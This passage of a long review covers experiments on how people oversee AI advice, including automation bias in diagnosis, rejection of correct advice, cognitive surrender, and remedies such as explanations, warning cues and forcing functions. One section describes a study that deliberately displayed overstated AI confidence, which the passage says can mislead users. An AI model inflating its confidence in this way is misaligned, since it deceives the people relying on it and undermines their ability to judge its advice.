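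The average is a poor guide to any particular clinic because nearly 98% of the variation between results reflected real differences between experiments rather than chance. Much of that variation remains unexplained. The experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, and ChatGPT was not released until November 2022, so few of them can have tested advice from a modern language model.

A more recent review, *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), covers part of the gap for medicine but does not pool results. Sánchez searched the literature in July and August 2026 and found one randomised trial of AI help with open-ended diagnosis. Physicians with access to GPT-4, an OpenAI language model released in 2023, scored 76%, against 74% for physicians without it, and chance could explain the difference. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. This matches the older pattern, in which people paired with a stronger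 machine perform well below the machine alone.

### Following wrong advice

Wrong suggestions made radiologists much less accurate in a 2023 experiment, though experience gave some protection. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they described as an AI system. The researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. They made the first ten correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and then made 12 of the other 40 wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were about 82% and 45%.

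Training physicians to use AI does not remove the problem either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of a language model's output. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six patients from written descriptions and could choose whether to consult recommendations from GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

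About 70% of the physicians in each group chose to consult the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician. Graders who did not know each physician's group scored the quality of the reasoning. Physicians with unaltered advice averaged 84.9% and those with the planted errors 73.3%, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. Only half of the cases contained errors, so if the whole loss fell on those cases, physicians lost about 28 points on each. Because the trial had no group without AI, it cannot show whether flawed advice is worse than none. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a remedy on 72 physicians.

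A doctor and a machine can independently give the same wrong answer. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, found a way to estimate how often this happens. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with patients simulated by a language model. An AI assistant followed each conversation and proposed diagnoses, which were shown to the doctor in some consultations and hidden in the others. The researchers did not plant errors because the assistant made enough without them.

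When the assistant was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched its proposals in 55.8% of consultations if the doctor could see them and in 38.8% if not. So perhaps 70% of the apparent over-reliance was doctors and the assistant independently making the same mistakes, as happens in hard cases. The remaining difference of 17 points could be chance in so small an experiment (P = 0.09). The share of consultations in which the doctor listed the right diagnosis among up to three rose from 62.3% without the assistant to 74.6% with it. One of the three authors works for the company that makes the assistant, and the doctors in the comparison group had no reference works to consult, although they would in real practice.

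People may also accept advice that they distrust. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), 59 nurses and nine physicians in an online panel each accepted or rejected 21 recommendations, 11 of which were wrong. The participants reported less trust in the wrong recommendations than in the right ones, yet they accepted half of the wrong ones and rejected 16% of the right ones.

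Under the override condition, reviewers who catch 50% of a machine's errors and reject 16% of its correct answers improve on its accuracy only if it is right less than about 75% of the time. This estimate is generous because it assumes that reviewers who reject a wrong diagnosis then find the right one. These participants also learned after every case whether the recommendation had been right, so they soon knew that the machine often failed and had more reason to check it than users of a more reliable machine would.

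Discriminatory advice is harder to catch than a wrong diagnosis, because a single case may contain nothing that looks like a mistake. If a program recommends rejecting a woman's loan application, the bank clerk cannot see whether it would have approved the same application from a man. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested human oversight of such advice in an experiment with 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. They made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a discriminatory AI or one designed to be fair.

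The professionals were about equally likely to follow the fair AI and the discriminatory one, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Decisions made with the fair AI showed less gender bias, but the participants' own biases still affected those decisions. In interviews afterwards, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness and reported having little guidance on when to override a recommendation. Some may therefore have noticed a bias but not considered it their job to correct it, in which case better detection alone would not have helped.

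### Rejecting right advice

Dermatologists in a German experiment made the opposite mistake far more often. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, showed each of 223 dermatologists 24 pictures of skin lesions. The dermatologists rated each lesion on a scale from definitely benign to definitely malignant, then saw the AI's rating and could revise their own. The researchers told them the AI was about 80% accurate, and it classified 19 of the 24 lesions correctly.

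The dermatologists switched to the right answer in only 139 of the 1,384 cases where their first answer was wrong and the AI was right, a relative AI reliance of 10%. They kept the right answer in 487 of the 569 cases where their first answer was right and the AI was wrong, a relative self-reliance of 86%. Their average accuracy rose from about 64% to 65%. If they had copied the AI every time, they would have been right in 79% of cases.

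Küper and colleagues' scoring makes the dermatologists look less responsive to the AI's advice than they were, because it counted every rating near the middle of the scale, from 41 to 60, as wrong. A dermatologist who first rated a malignant lesion at 30, saw the AI's rating of 80 and moved up to 55 had given the advice considerable weight, but was counted as failing to switch. The same rule counted a drop from 65 to 58 as giving up a right answer. This may explain the odd result that the dermatologists gave up right answers after wrong advice (14%) more often than they gave up wrong answers after right advice (10%). But a measure without this problem also shows little reliance, with the dermatologists moving on average only about a tenth of the way from their own rating towards the AI's.

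People who trusted the advice less or had more years in practice tended to rely on it less, but neither factor mattered much. Trust explained about 6% of the variation in how far people followed the advice, and dermatologists with more than five years of experience gained no less from the AI than their junior colleagues.

The radiologists whom Agarwal and colleagues studied also gave an AI too little weight, and they had other difficulties as well. In the experiment, 227 professional radiologists, most of whom worked for companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals, read chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients. The experimenters varied whether the radiologists also saw the AI's probabilities and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI was never given. No definitive test exists for most of the conditions involved, so Agarwal and colleagues treated the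 average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists as the right answer.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its predictions, their estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's but on average became no more accurate. The clinical history did improve their estimates, which shows that radiologists can contribute something the AI lacks.

The average was flat because gains and losses of similar size offset each other. Advice helped when the AI predicted with confidence that a condition was absent, and when the radiologist was unsure. It hurt when the AI's prediction was uncertain, and when the radiologist had already ruled the condition out with good reason. With the AI, 48% of the radiologists became more accurate.

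Agarwal and colleagues explain this with the model of belief described earlier, in which an ideal reasoner gives a weight of 1 to both the AI's report and their own evidence. The radiologists behaved as if they gave the report a weight of 0.26 and their own evidence 0.88, and as if the report were independent of what they had seen on the X-ray.

In the earlier double-counting example, the doctor's correct estimate after the machine's report was 64% if the machine had independent evidence and 31% if it had only detected the same sign as the doctor. A doctor with the radiologists' weights would estimate 41% in both cases, which is too low in the first and too high in the second. "Under-reliance" therefore describes only the first error.

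Sometimes the radiologists adjusted their estimates in the wrong direction. A 30% prediction from an AI is high for a condition that few patients have, but it should reassure a radiologist who already strongly suspects the condition from the X-ray, because an AI that detected the same signs would normally have given a higher figure. Radiologists who saw AI predictions between 20% and 60% raised their estimates on average, when an ideal reasoner would have lowered them. The researchers calculated that anyone who ignored the overlap between the AI's information and their own would have moved the wrong way in 22.5% of readings, and in those readings the radiologists did do worse with the AI.

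The AI in this experiment dates from 2019 and was trained only on X-rays. A newer system with access to the clinical history might leave radiologists with less to add. It would also use more of the same evidence as the radiologists, giving them more opportunity to count that evidence twice.

Some experts make good use of advice. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players over 24 competitive matches. For one type of question, a team agreed on an answer, saw suggestions from two AI teammates with explanations and confidence scores, and then gave a final answer. The teams did better than either the players or the AIs alone. They missed a correct suggestion in 3.9% of cases and abandoned a correct answer for a wrong suggestion in 1.7%.

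The quiz differed from the medical experiments in ways that probably helped. It used questions written so that people and machines would fail on different ones, which gave each more chances to correct the other. Players chose their AI teammates and watched them succeed and fail over many questions, and the share of inaccurate answers fell from 28% to 18% as the rounds went on. In the other part of the game, players could also silence an AI that answered too rashly, and eight of the nine teams scored more points by doing so.

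Even these players failed to adopt a correct answer from one AI 64.5% of the time when their own first answer was wrong and the other AI agreed with it. A second AI, often meant as a safeguard, could thus reinforce a mistake. When players and AIs disagreed, using the AI's confidence to choose between their answers did little better than chance.

### Cognitive surrender

Someone who consults a chatbot may not have formed their own answer to compare with its reply. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call adopting an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny "cognitive surrender". They distinguish this from cognitive offloading, in which a person deliberately delegates part of a task, as with a calculator, and keeps thinking about the rest.

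In three experiments, Shaw and Nave gave a total of 1,372 people short puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In a classic puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could ask a chatbot for help on each puzzle. Without telling them, the researchers had instructed it to give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others, with a short, confident explanation either way.

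In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with access to it solved 71.0% when it was set to give right answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones, though they consulted it only about half the time. When they consulted it, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Access to the chatbot raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, and people who had received more wrong answers were not noticeably less confident. Doctors who make mistakes without becoming less confident would have little reason to ask a colleague for a second opinion.

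The 80% figure requires the same caution as the agreement between doctors and the diagnostic assistant, because the chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway, and participants without the chatbot got more than half of the puzzles wrong. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm. If the chatbot was right about half the time, people with access to it solved about 51% of the puzzles, so even this very unreliable chatbot slightly improved their accuracy on average.

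It is also uncertain whether these people stopped thinking. Shaw and Nave counted anyone who followed a wrong answer as having surrendered, but a person who worked through the puzzle and reached the same wrong answer would look identical in the data. Trusting a chatbot that normally solves such puzzles is not foolish either, and Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better reasoner can be the best policy. Their account gains some support from the finding that people followed fewer wrong answers if they scored higher on a test of reasoning ability, and more if they trusted AI more.

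In another of the experiments, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% among the other participants, and followed slightly more of its right ones. They were therefore better at telling right advice from wrong, but they still accepted most of the wrong answers, even after seeing the chatbot fail.

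Reliance on direct answers may also make later errors harder to notice. In *The efficiency-accountability tradeoff in AI integration*, Nicolas Spatola (2024) gave people reasoning problems and a chatbot that supplied the answers, instructions for solving the problems, or both. People relied more on the chatbot when it gave answers. In a second experiment, the chatbot began to give wrong guidance on new problems, and people who had grown used to direct answers did worse on them. This resembles Bainbridge's warning that operators who follow advice get no practice in thinking, but the effect appeared within a single experiment rather than over years of work. However, the participants were solving puzzles and may have lacked the kind of skill that a radiologist who already knows how to read a scan can fall back on.

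### What planted errors and written cases can show

The percentages in these experiments look as if one could compare them, but they count different things.

| Experiment | Share of advice that was wrong | Wrong advice followed | Right advice rejected | Cases counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Küper and colleagues | 21% | 14% | 90% | Those where either the first answer or the advice was right, but not both |
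| Choudhury and colleagues | 52% | 50% | 16% | All |
| Shaw and Nave, first experiment | About 50% | 80% | 7% | Those where the person consulted the chatbot |

The dermatologists seem to reject nearly all good advice, while the puzzle-solvers seem to reject almost none. Part of this gap is real, because the dermatologists were professionals judging familiar material. But the studies also counted different cases. Küper and colleagues left out the many cases in which the dermatologist and the AI were both right from the start, and Shaw and Nave counted only people who had decided to ask for help. A hospital therefore could not expect its own doctors to match any rate in the table.

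Planting errors lets the researcher assign wrong advice at random, so if the people who receive it make more mistakes, the advice must have caused the increase. It also saves time, because an accurate machine makes few errors of its own.

Machines in these experiments fail far more often than most hospitals would tolerate. Frequent failure may keep participants alert, so people might catch a smaller share of the errors made by a machine that seldom fails. The vigilance research that Bainbridge drew on suggests this. But the experiments could also overstate how much people trust machines. Participants who get no feedback, and who expect a chatbot to be as reliable as the one they use at home, may trust it more than a machine whose record they knew.

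A planted error may also be easier or harder to spot than a real one. Küper and colleagues chose at random which lesions their AI would get wrong, so some were probably lesions that any dermatologist could classify. Real machines tend to fail on unusual or ambiguous cases, which are also hard for people. In the consultations with an unseen assistant, doctors often made the same mistakes as the machine without any prompting, which suggests that this difference is important. Experiments that use a real system's predictions, as Agarwal and colleagues did, avoid this problem, but the researcher cannot control which cases the system gets wrong.

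Written cases, or vignettes, leave out much of medical work. Someone has already selected the relevant facts, and the doctor cannot re-examine the patient, order another test or wait a day to see what happens. Nor can a colleague or a laboratory result correct a wrong diagnosis, as may happen in a hospital. But the physicians in Pakistan had more than 12 minutes for each case and no other patients waiting. A busy emergency department offers more chances to catch an error but less time to use them, so doctors there might catch more errors or fewer. Steven Shaw expressed a similar reservation about the puzzle experiments in PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, saying that they demonstrate the phenomenon cleanly but do not map how people use AI in ordinary life.

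The participants also had little at stake. Nobody would fall ill if they were wrong, and the dermatologists were not paid. Some evidence suggests that this matters less for professionals than one might fear. Agarwal and colleagues offered some of their radiologists a $120 bonus that depended on accuracy, and it made no significant difference. The radiologists in the experiment were also about as accurate as those who had originally read the same X-rays for real patients. Money and feedback together did change how people treated the chatbot in Shaw and Nave's puzzles, but participants received both or neither, so it is unclear which was responsible.

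A bonus is a poor substitute for the risk of a lawsuit or a patient's death. Doctors who fear harming someone might check the machine's answer more carefully than volunteers do, but those who fear blame might follow it more readily, as McLaughlin and Spiess suggest a judge would.

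## Controlled experiments on attempts to improve calibration

Researchers have tried many ways of helping people catch a machine's errors. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a paper on AI-supported fact-checking, sorts most of them into those that push people to consider the evidence for themselves and those that show people how the machine works or how reliable it is. Some radiology researchers now favour the more drastic remedy of no longer giving the same task to both a person and a machine.

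A remedy for over-reliance can easily lead people to reject too much correct advice. In terms of the override condition, it should raise *h*, the share of wrong answers that people catch, without raising *f*, the share of right answers that they override. If both rise or fall together, the remedy may only have changed how willing people are to follow advice.

### Explanations

An explanation is meant to expose bad reasoning. If a program classifies a beer review as positive and highlights the word "great" in "not that great", the reader should notice the mistake. Early studies found that explanations made people more accurate, but Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that the AI in those studies was more accurate than the people using it, so simply following its advice more often would have made them more accurate.

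Bansal and colleagues recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from the American law school admission test. They chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as the participants. Some participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words or a short written argument.

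People judging beer reviews were right 82% of the time on their own and 89% of the time when they saw the AI's answer and confidence. The AI alone was right 84% of the time. When the AI also highlighted the words behind its answer, people were right 88% of the time. Explanations brought no significant gain on any of the three tasks, even when a person had prepared them. On beer reviews and logic questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

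Book reviews were an exception, where explanations raised accuracy by about five percentage points on the reviews the AI got wrong. Most people could classify those reviews correctly without help, and Bansal and colleagues suspect that participants learned to be wary from seeing such obvious mistakes.

Another version gave arguments for both possible answers whenever the AI's confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, as intended, but they still had to solve the problem themselves, and their final decisions were no more accurate.

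Newer experiments with language models and written explanations have mostly found the same thing. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6% but did not make people better at overriding wrong advice. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a large experiment in which explanations alone made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the answers cited sources or when a wrong explanation contradicted itself, since both gave them something specific to check.

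Vasconcelos et al. offer the best defense of explanations. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right, and that most earlier explanations saved no effort. Reading an AI's explanation of a passage takes about as long as reading the passage. If an explanation made checking much easier than doing the task, people would use it to check.

Participants had to find the correct exit from a maze, out of four, with advice from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall. Highlighting the route made no notable difference in mazes of 10 × 10 or 25 × 25 squares. In mazes of 50 × 50 squares, which are laborious to solve but still quick to check, it reduced over-reliance and made people more accurate.

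The other experiments supported the same account. People over-relied less when the explanation was easier to check than a written list of directions ("left, up, right") and when a correct answer earned them more money. So over-reliance is partly a choice about how much effort to make, and employers can influence that choice through pay and workload as well as software.

But a maze is an unusually favourable case, because a wrong explanation always contains a visible error. Wrong medical explanations often don't. A heatmap, for example, colours the parts of an X-ray that most influenced the AI's diagnosis. This shows the doctor where to look, but the doctor must still decide whether the shadow there is pneumonia, which was the original task.

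*A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026) compared types of explanation by showing physicians one right and one wrong AI diagnosis with each type. Across all types, physicians trusted about half of the wrong diagnoses, and heatmaps led to the most false diagnoses. The best type combined a box drawn around the suspicious area with a written report, but even with this type, 32% of the physicians' diagnoses were false and another 20% were partly false. Because there were so few cases per type, the ranking is less certain than the general finding that no type came close to preventing false diagnoses.

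*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, reports more promising results for explanations that invite comparison. One design presented evidence for and against a diagnosis, and another showed the doctor similar past cases. Both improved accuracy, but the studies had only 10 and 16 participants. A larger experiment, with 118 participants, found that people liked ordinary heatmaps less than images showing what would have changed the AI's answer. It also found higher trust and satisfaction, but these are weak evidence about whether people caught more errors.

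Studies also disagree on the best form of explanation. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites an experiment in which radiologists did better with explanations that pointed to features of the image than with explanations based on typical examples. In another experiment it cites, explanations helped less experienced clinicians most and did not significantly help experts. We would expect this second result under the cost account, since an expert can often read the scan as quickly as the explanation.

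### Confidence displays and warning cues

A confidence display takes seconds to read and shows people which answers deserve a closer look. It was useful in Bansal and colleagues' experiment, where the AI misclassified eight of 50 beer reviews and seven of those eight were in the half with lower AI confidence. However, language models can give wrong answers with high confidence, so some researchers use a different source of warnings.

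Qazi and colleagues tested a cue of this kind in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, posted in June 2026. Their first trial had found that flawed advice from a language model lowered trained physicians' scores by 14 percentage points. In the new trial, 72 physicians with training in AI assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, an OpenAI language model. The researchers had planted clinically significant errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

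Physicians in the control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark, which was meant to set realistic expectations. For this group, each recommendation came with a numerical accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light, both based on the average of ratings from three language models of different families. Reviewers who did not know which group a physician was in scored the quality of the physicians' reasoning. The group with the cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

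The gain is about half the loss in the first trial, though the comparison is rough because the two trials used different models. If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, it would be about 15 points on each. The interval includes both a trivial benefit and a very large one. The same physicians received both the benchmark figure and the traffic lights, so the trial also cannot show which of them helped.

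The traffic light is also machine advice, so it can be wrong. A green light on a wrong recommendation is the more worrying failure, because it gives the physician a reason to stop checking. In the prescribing experiment described earlier, people whose software failed to raise an alert missed more errors than people with no software, which suggests that physicians might miss more errors after a false green light. The experienced quiz players also tended to stay with a wrong answer when a second AI agreed with it. Using three models from different families makes a shared mistake less likely, but language models learn from much of the same text and may well share some misconceptions.

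A hypothetical example shows how reliably a cue must flag errors to be useful. Suppose a machine makes 100 errors in 1,000 recommendations, and a doctor without a cue catches 60 of them. The cue is a light that turns red or green. The doctor checks more carefully when it is red, catching 85% of those errors, but relaxes when it is green, catching only 20%. If the light turns red for 80 of the 100 errors, the doctor catches 72. If it turns red for only 40, the doctor catches 46, fewer than without the cue. The doctor breaks even when the light turns red for about 62 of the errors.

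False warnings would also be far more common in a clinic than in the trial. Suppose the light turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. In an experiment where half the recommendations are wrong, one in nine red lights is a false alarm. If only one recommendation in ten is wrong, more than half are false alarms, and doctors may learn to ignore the light, as Parasuraman and Riley described. A hospital that wanted to use such a cue would need to measure, on its own cases, how often it misses wrong recommendations and how often it flags right ones.

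Simpler warnings have a mixed record. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* describes an experiment in which 400 people answered logic questions or estimated quantities from images with a language model's help. The experiment tested a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of words about which the model was uncertain, and advice that implied the answer without stating it. Each reduced over-reliance in some versions of the experiment but generally failed to improve appropriate reliance. In some conditions, people became more confident after relying on the model inappropriately.

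### Deliberately overstated confidence

The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study gave an AI's predictions too little weight. If people discount a machine's confidence, exaggerating it might correct for this. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou tested this idea in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (2022) on ordinary people doing tasks such as matching a painting to its period or a photograph to its city.

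Participants moved a pointer along a scale between two possible answers, saw the advice marked on the same scale, and could then move the pointer again. The advice came from averaging the answers of earlier participants, which served as a stand-in for an AI. It was roughly calibrated and about 80% accurate. People left their answers unchanged about half the time. The researchers trained a model to predict these reactions and used it to find the most helpful distortion of the form

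log odds of displayed confidence = α × log odds of true confidence + β

The distortion never changes which answer the machine recommends. If α and β are both 1, for example, the machine would display 70% confidence as 86% and 50% confidence as 73%.

In a test on new participants in Britain, people's final accuracy was 5.2 percentage points higher when the advice came with overstated confidence than when it came with honest confidence. The gain was 8.5 points for paintings and 1.7 for cities. American participants also did better with overstated confidence on nearly all of the four tasks.

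The advice was right about 90% of the paintings, while people without advice were right about 64%, so almost anything that made people more compliant would have made them more accurate. This may be why the result seems to contradict the case for a well-calibrated machine. The study's simulations support this explanation, since overstating confidence added 3.1 points when the advice was 85% accurate but only 0.7 when it was 75% accurate.

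The harm occurs when the machine is wrong. In Vodrahalli and colleagues' model of behaviour, people are most likely to change their answer when the advice is confidently wrong, because most of them start with the right answer and the advice contradicts it. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) shows a similar pattern among experts. When Agarwal and colleagues' radiologists saw a confident prediction, they changed their assessments most if it contradicted a firm opinion of their own.

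Exaggeration is also risky when some mistakes are worse than others. In the earlier example, a doctor should order a test whenever the risk of disease exceeds about 9%. If a machine gives a patient a 90% chance of being healthy, that implies a 10% risk of disease, so the doctor should order the test. With α and β equal to 1, the same machine would display 96%, and a doctor who believed this number would put the risk at 4% and send the patient home.

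Vodrahalli and colleagues write that their method is not suitable for practical use and acknowledge that it can mislead people. They tested no experts and did not study how users would adapt over time. A doctor who discovered that "86%" meant 70% would have good reason to discount every later figure, which would leave the hospital with the original reliance problem and less accurate confidence figures.

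### Making people think first

Explanations and confidence displays both fail if people ignore them. A cognitive forcing function interrupts a quick decision so that the person has to think, as a checklist or a compulsory pause does in medicine. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such functions with 199 people recruited online. Depending on the design, participants had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it.

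Participants looked at a picture of a meal, picked out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly in 75% of cases. The experiment compared the forcing designs with two ordinary designs, which showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and with a condition without AI.

| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
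|---|---|---|---|
| **AI wrong: followed its choice of ingredient** | – | 64% | 48% |
| **AI wrong: picked the right ingredient** | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| **All cases: picked the right ingredient** | 42% | 56% | 57% |

People corrected more than three times as large a share of the AI's errors when they were forced to think. But they still did much worse on the cases the AI got wrong than people who worked without it. Overall accuracy barely changed, so they must have lost almost as much on the cases the AI got right, where the figures imply that accuracy fell from about 72% to about 67%.

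A hospital might still accept this trade-off if the machine's errors were more dangerous than the doctor's, but the experiment provides little reason to slow doctors down if the only goal is more correct diagnoses.

Users rated the forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 on a five-point scale compared with 2.64. Average trust and willingness to use the system were also slightly lower, though chance could explain those differences. The people who trusted or liked a system most did worst when it was wrong. A hospital that chose software by user satisfaction might therefore get the version whose errors its staff were least likely to catch.

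The benefit was also uneven. Buçinca and colleagues divided participants into two groups by "need for cognition", or how much they enjoy effortful thinking. Both groups became better at picking the right ingredient when the AI was wrong. On the stricter test of choosing both the ingredient and the best replacement, people who enjoyed thinking improved from 2% to 11%, while the others went from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. Buçinca and colleagues warn that such designs may widen the gap between people already inclined to check and those who are not.

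Forcing is probably a poor choice for people who already reject too much advice. The dermatologists in the German experiment, who seldom adopted the AI's right answers, had to rate every lesion before seeing the AI's rating, which is one of Buçinca and colleagues' three forcing designs. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how much committing to an answer first made them resist the advice, but they didn't need more encouragement to rely on their own judgment. An employer would need to know whether its staff accept too much advice or too little before choosing forcing.

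### Training and practice with the machine's errors

The simplest form of training is a warning that the machine makes mistakes. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports three experiments in which people classified images of tissue from imaginary patients with help from a biased AI. Warnings made them less likely to adopt its bias. The diseases and the images were fictitious, so participants had no medical knowledge that might have alerted them to the errors without a warning.

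General knowledge that a machine makes errors is not enough for a doctor to identify which recommendations are wrong. In Qazi and colleagues' first trial, planted errors misled the physicians despite their training.

Practice with visible errors might teach people when to distrust the AI, provided that the errors follow a pattern. Participants in Bansal and colleagues' experiment learned after every question whether they had been right, and those judging book reviews seem to have grown warier of the AI as its obvious mistakes accumulated. Vasconcelos and colleagues gave participants ten practice mazes in the easier conditions, with the AI wrong on two of them, because people in pilot studies had behaved erratically before they got used to the AI. The practice did not eliminate over-reliance, but the researchers had spread the AI's errors evenly across long, medium and short routes, so there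 was no pattern for participants to learn.

Seeing a machine make errors can also lead people to rely on it too little. Vasconcelos and colleagues gave no feedback after the practice stage, partly because people react strongly to seeing an algorithm err. A training course full of the machine's mistakes might produce algorithm aversion in an entire staff.

Testing doctors only on wrong advice can make a harmful training course look effective. Suppose a machine is 90% accurate, and a doctor catches 60% of its errors but wrongly overrides 5% of its correct answers. Together they are right 91.5% of the time. A course that teaches the doctor to be suspicious then raises those rates to 80% and 15%. In 1,000 cases, the doctor now catches 20 more errors but overrides 90 more correct answers, so joint accuracy falls to 84.5%.

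A training course that showed an accurate machine's errors at their natural rate would take far too long, but a course that collected the errors would lead trainees to overestimate how often the machine fails. A sensible compromise might be to use a collection of errors to teach where the machine fails, then state separately how rare those errors are. The final test should include correct advice as well as wrong advice.

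Feedback does not always make people reject good advice along with bad. When participants in Shaw and Nave's puzzle-solving study received feedback and payment, they rejected more of the chatbot's wrong answers without rejecting more of its right ones. But the chatbot was wrong often enough for them to learn quickly.

### Attention reminders

Designers often try to keep people attentive while they supervise a machine that acts on its own. On a track in Sweden, Volvo Cars tested reminders to stay attentive and instructions about the limits of the car's automation. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) describes three experiments with 106 drivers. In two of them, 76 drivers supervised a car that steered and braked almost perfectly for 30 minutes and then failed to react to an obstacle.

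In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021), a hidden safety driver in the back seat helped to simulate the automation while the car followed another vehicle at up to 70 km/h. After half an hour, the vehicle in front swerved out of the lane and revealed a stationary inflatable car or a garbage bag. The participant had about three seconds to steer or brake. Both objects had also been visible for a few seconds earlier, as the car came over a crest.

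Sixty of the 76 drivers had received detailed classroom training, which explained that the car might not react to objects in its lane. The other 16 had received written instructions. A warning appeared on the dashboard if drivers looked away for too long or too often. Thirty drivers also had to keep their hands on the wheel and received reminders if they let go.

The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) still hit the obstacle while looking at it. The crash rate was similar whether or not drivers had to hold the wheel. Of those who crashed, 95% said afterwards that they had expected the car to act, despite having been told otherwise. Victor and colleagues conclude that attention involves both looking in the right direction and understanding the need to act.

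Attention still mattered, since about 70% of the drivers who crashed had spent relatively little time looking at the road ahead during the previous half hour. Because every driver was subject to the attention reminders, the experiment cannot show how many more would have crashed without them. It shows only that more than a quarter of all the drivers crashed despite reminders, instructions and hands on the wheel.

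Every driver who crashed reported high trust in the car. But drivers rated their trust after the event, when those who had just hit an obstacle may have been looking for an explanation. Using video and sensors in the car, Pipkorn and colleagues found that high-trust drivers also reacted more slowly or not at all.

A clear request to take over worked much better. In *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving* (Pipkorn, 2022), the car took full responsibility for driving, then asked the driver to resume control before the same kind of obstacle appeared. None of these drivers crashed, even though they had been free to stop watching the road. For up to 15 seconds after the request, they looked at the road less than in ordinary driving, so a later request might have been less safe.

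This remedy requires a machine that can predict when a human will need to take over. The drivers who crashed were supervising a system that could not detect the obstacle and so could not warn them about it. For a diagnostic program, the equivalent of a take-over request would be referring certain cases to a doctor instead of answering them.

### Dividing cases between person and machine

If people cannot tell when to follow a machine, an organisation can go further and divide the work between them in advance, so that fewer decisions require anyone to judge the machine's advice. Pranav Rajpurkar, an AI researcher at Harvard, and Eric Topol, a cardiologist, proposed this for radiology in a 2025 editorial. "Radiologists don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves," Rajpurkar said in *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), a press release from the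 Radiological Society of North America.

Rajpurkar and Topol describe three arrangements. The AI can work first, for example by summarising the patient's records before a radiologist reads the scan. The radiologist can work first and leave the AI to draft the report. Or the clinic can allocate cases, with the AI handling some alone, radiologists handling others, and both sharing the rest. Carey reports in *Informatics leaders propose AI model integration framework* that Rajpurkar and Topol favour allocation. In the simplest form of allocation, the AI clears normal scans and radiologists see only those that might be abnormal.

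The first two arrangements mostly move the problem elsewhere. A radiologist who reads an AI's summary of the records may make an error of omission by missing a detail that the summary left out. Someone also has to check the draft report. Carey reports that Rajpurkar and Topol themselves think AI must get much better at managing clinical context before clinics can widely adopt the arrangement in which it works first.

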